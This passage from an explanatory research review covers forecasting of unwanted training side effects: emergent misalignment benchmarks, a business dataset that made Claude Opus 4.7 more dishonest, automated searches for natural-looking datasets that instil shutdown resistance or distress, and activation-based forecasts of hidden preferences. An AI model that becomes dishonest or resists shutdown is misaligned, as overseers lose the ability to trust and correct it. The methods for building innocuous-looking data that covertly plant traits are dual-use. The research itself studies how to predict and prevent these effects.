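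- The base rate is how often this failure emerged in the earlier runs.
- The push is a score for how coherently the data encourage this particular failure. GPT-5 searches the dataset and writes a report on its flaws, and a language model then scores the report five times for each failure mode.
- The breadth is the highest push score that the dataset gets for any failure mode.
- The starting rate is how often the model picks the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

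A logistic regression turns these into a probability p:

log(p/(1 − p)) = k0 + k1·(base rate) + k2·(push) + k3·(breadth) + k4·(starting rate)

The team estimated the five coefficients from the earlier runs. If a signal raises the right-hand side by 1, it multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise a forecast from 22 to 43 per cent. The team chose this simple formula because more flexible formulas fitted the weaker models too closely and did worse on stronger models.

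Of the two scores that come from reading the data, the fitted formula relies almost entirely on breadth. This fits the surprising feature of emergent misalignment, that flawed data can make a model worse in general. A dataset that pushes a model strongly towards sycophancy may therefore also make it deceptive, even if the data contain no deception. The breadth score correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged. But a dataset's breadth score is the same for every failure mode, so the forecaster is better suited to predicting whether a dataset will do harm than which harm it will do.

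The main measure of success is the AUROC, the same ranking score as in the bracket experiments. Here it is the probability that a question where the failure emerged gets a higher forecast than one where it didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Four signals with the logistic model | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 |
| Open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
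| Seventeen prompted frontier models | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Each model forecasting its own training | 0.448 |

The prompted models saw 100 training examples, a description of the failure and how often the model showed it before training, but most did little better than guessing. The models that forecast their own training did slightly worse than guessing. They were also weaker than the frontier forecasters, so this result doesn't show that models are especially bad at predicting themselves.

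GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the questions almost as well as the logistic model once it had the four signals, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the logistic model, where lower is better. Answering "22 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.173. The logistic model reduces the error of that constant forecast by a little under a quarter, while GPT-5.6 Sol does worse than the constant forecast. Past runs are useful here because they show how often a worrying dataset causes a measurable failure.

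### What the benchmark leaves untested

Choosing a misaligned answer from a list is different from misbehaving in a conversation. Also, 15 per cent of the failures that emerged from data other than the harmless sets involved an average increase of less than one percentage point. These small increases don't account for the good result, since the AUROC rose to 0.828 when Chen and colleagues required an increase of at least two points.

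One test of the forecasts' practical value used them to clean training data. A language model read 1,000 real conversations from the UltraChat collection and removed those that seemed to cause the predicted failures. For all four models tested, training on the remaining conversations led to the smallest increase in misalignment on the multiple-choice questions, or tied for the smallest. But the comparison with deleting the same number of conversations at random gave mixed results, so part of the benefit may come from having fewer conversations.

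The team then examined GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which one AI system probes another over many turns of conversation. The misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the cleaned data and by 0.13 after training on the full dataset. The error bars overlap, so it is unclear whether the cleaning helped.

All the training sets had about 1,000 examples, and all the runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Anyone who applies the fitted formula to millions of examples or to reinforcement learning is assuming that the same relationships hold. The formula also can only forecast failures that someone has already named. Chen and colleagues suggest that the breadth score might warn of failures nobody has listed, but they haven't tested this.

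### A side effect in a released model

Surprising side effects also occur in commercial training. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that was meant to teach business skills to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but made the model more dishonest. This became known only after the model's release. The paper's source is Anthropic's system card (a safety and performance report) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8.

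Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 is markedly more honest when it works as an agent but somewhat less resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a task to redirect the model. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, an online review of the system card, thezvi attributes some of this weakness to the removal of the training. Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 at running a simulated vending-machine business for a year. At the highest effort setting, it turned $500 into about $3,000, while Opus 4.7 ended with almost $11,000.

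These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the dataset, because the two models may differ in other ways. If thezvi is right, though, the data that made Opus 4.7 dishonest also taught it something useful. To decide whether to remove a dataset, developers would then need to forecast what they would lose by removing it, as well as whether it would cause dishonesty.

### Searching for surprising datasets

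Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test theories of why such effects occur. Ye and colleagues therefore automated the search for more. They started from eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. For each, they looked for datasets that cause it, look like ordinary training data and don't reveal the effect to a reader.

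One of their four methods imitates evolution. A language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets and then about 150 conversations for each. A small model with 1.7 billion weights trains on these conversations and answers test questions, while other models judge whether the data look natural and whether the side effect is easy to guess. A language model then makes small changes to the best descriptions to produce the next generation. A second method uses reinforcement learning to train a model that rewrites ordinary examples, rewarding it more for examples that push the small model further towards the behaviour. The other two methods rewrite or select existing data using a model told to adopt the target trait.

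A long search can find candidates that score well only because its judges made mistakes, so Ye and colleagues checked the results with stronger models that had played no part in the search. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still made the intended behaviour more frequent than it was in the untrained model. In one of these, the conversations are everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the trained model apologises repeatedly when criticised.

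The side effects often carried over to other models. When the team trained five more models from two families on each dataset, 72 per cent of the datasets produced their side effect in all five. The share fell from 84 per cent for datasets whose effect the AI judges guessed correctly to 53 per cent for those where all three judges failed. Perhaps some of the most surprising datasets depend on quirks of the small model used in the search.

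The collection came from a search for unusual cases, so its size is weak evidence of how often ordinary data have side effects. Many of the effects are also modest, and some disappear when someone repeats the training, as the earlier results on random seeds suggest.

### Can people or models guess the effect?

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read datasets from the collection and choose which of the eight behaviours each one causes. They excluded four who failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions about 64 datasets. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86 per cent.

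Random guessing among the eight options would be right 50 per cent of the time, because many datasets cause several of the behaviours and the team counted any of them as correct. When the team accepted only the behaviour that the search had aimed for, the chance level fell to 12.5 per cent. On this stricter measure the researchers scored 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did much better, at 57 per cent.

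The figure of 86 per cent is less impressive given that 67 per cent of the datasets caused resistance to shutdown. Someone who always predicted this resistance would have been right slightly more often than the researchers. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually predicted resistance to shutdown, and most of its remaining correct answers came from that prediction. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously often answered with disclaimers or standard refusals.

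The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right only 48.8 per cent of the time in *Alignment Forecasting*, on a version of the test where chance is also 50 per cent. The tasks differ enough to explain much of this gap. In the study by Ye and colleagues, the model is told that the dataset causes at least one of eight behaviours and only has to pick one. In AlignmentForecastBench, the failure does not emerge in most cases, and the forecaster has to judge whether a change will exceed a limit specific to the trained model. The prompts describe how the limit works but don't give its value, because calculating it would take six training runs.

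A doctor may similarly be good at telling which of eight diseases a sick patient has but bad at predicting which healthy people will fall ill. The results with the four signals support this comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the dangers well once it had them but still gave poor probabilities.

The choice of datasets also affects the scores. Chen and colleagues removed flawed answers that an AI reviewer would probably have flagged, so the remaining flaws are hard to spot by design. Ye and colleagues picked 64 datasets of varying difficulty, measured by how many of three AI judges, including a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed to guess the intended effect. If the datasets were split evenly between those that zero, one, two and three judges got wrong, the judges would average 50 per cent on the strict measure however good they were. The 57 per cent therefore partly reflects the selection, and neither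 study gives a general success rate for predicting side effects.

### Reading the model's activations

A forecaster with access to the model can also study how it responds to the data internally. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. Some methods use these activations to estimate the effects of training, without having to change any weights.

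Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, apply this idea to character traits. To find the vector for sycophancy, researchers collect sycophantic and ordinary answers, average the model's activations for each group, and subtract the ordinary average from the sycophantic one. This gives a direction in the space of activations. Before training, they can check whether the answers in the training data lie further along this direction than the answers the model would have given. If so, they would expect training to make the model more sycophantic. They need to name the trait in advance and have examples of it.

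Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do not need examples of the trait. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the untrained model on each training example and record the activations at the last token, in every layer.
2. Average these over all the examples, which gives one vector h for each layer.
3. Ask the untrained model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and add α·h to the activations in each layer while it answers.
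4. Count how often the behaviour appears in the answers, and use this rate as the forecast.

The number α sets how strongly the data influence the answers. Averaging preserves whatever the examples have in common, while their differences tend to cancel. Adding the average to the activations should then nudge the model in roughly the same direction as training would.

The team tested this on datasets that had passed both human and AI screening for any hint of the preference they teach. For Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, the percentages of answers that named the target were:

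| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The forecast for Reagan correctly predicts an increase, but only a small fraction of the actual one. The forecast for New York is wrong, predicting a small rise in a preference that training almost eliminated. Keyword searches and a language model that read the data found nothing in any of the four cases, so even the Reagan forecast was more informative than those methods.

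Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A forecaster who doesn't know the outcome can't tell which value is best, so the reported results look better than a real forecast's would. The choice matters because a larger α doesn't always produce a stronger effect. With 16 training examples, the forecast for Reagan was 18.4 per cent at α = 1 and 20.2 per cent at α = 2, but it fell to 1.4 per cent at α = 3, where the model began producing repetitive nonsense. A fair test would choose α on some datasets and apply it to others.

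The team also forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after training. Training on harmless instructions that didn't mention safety raised the rate from 40.8 to 44.9 per cent, compared with a forecast of 52.1. The forecasts for secure and insecure code were both about 45 per cent. The actual rates were 47.9 per cent for secure code and 45.4 for insecure code, so in this experiment the harmless-looking data led to slightly more unsafe answers.

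The panda forecast took 449 seconds on one processor, compared with 2,519 seconds for the training run. However, the method needs access to the model's activations, which companies usually don't give to outsiders. Wang and colleagues also tested it only on datasets in which every example carried the hidden preference. If a dataset also contained ordinary examples, they could dilute the average until the signal disappears.

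### Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning

Before a reinforcement learning run, developers have only the problems, the reward and the starting model, because the model writes the answers it learns from during the run. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, studied whether these are enough to predict which mathematics problems a model will get better at. The study covers 18 training runs, most of them reinforcement learning, from two starting models with about 1.5 billion weights each. It is about gains in skill, but it also addresses how to tell a poor forecast from an unpredictable outcome, a problem that any forecast of motives would face.

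Duan looked at problems that the starting model solved in at most about 10 per cent of attempts and measured how much each run raised this rate. Given only the starting model and the problems, a good forecaster could in principle predict which problems a run would improve on, but only if different runs improve on the same ones.

To find out, Duan split the runs into two halves and calculated the correlation r between their average gains. The reliability of the average over all runs is then

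R = 2r/(1 + r)

and no forecast made beforehand can be expected to have a correlation above √R with that average. For example, r = 0.66 gives R of about 0.80 and a limit of 0.89. The actual limits for independent runs were 0.89 and 0.90 for the two starting models, so runs by different groups with different methods largely agreed on which problems improve.

A signal with correlation ρ captures a share ρ²/R of the explainable variance. The best signal available before training was the success rate of a larger model from the same family, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45, or shares of 0.30 and 0.24. The starting model's own success rate, which developers often use to select training problems, did worse, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29. Combining all the signals did not help. A language model also read the problems for one of the starting models and labelled them by topic, number of steps,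 need for a key insight and similar features, but these labels captured only 0.02 of the explainable variance. In the forecasts of misalignment, by contrast, reading the data was the most useful part.

Past runs were more informative. Duan used the gains of one existing trained model to predict the gains of a new run by a different group. The correlations were 0.52 and 0.34 for the two starting models, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier signals combined. A developer could apply this method by testing the starting model and one of its trained descendants a few dozen times on each problem.

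The forecast is still far from complete for any single run, because what the runs share accounts for only 28 and 36 per cent of the variation in one run's gains. Random error in measuring success explains only another 5 to 7 per cent, and most of the rest is specific to the run.

The two starting models also improved on different problems, with a correlation of only 0.25 between their average gains. Past runs are therefore most useful when they began from the same model. A company that trains a new base model has no such runs at first and would have to rely on the weaker signals or pay for a trial run.
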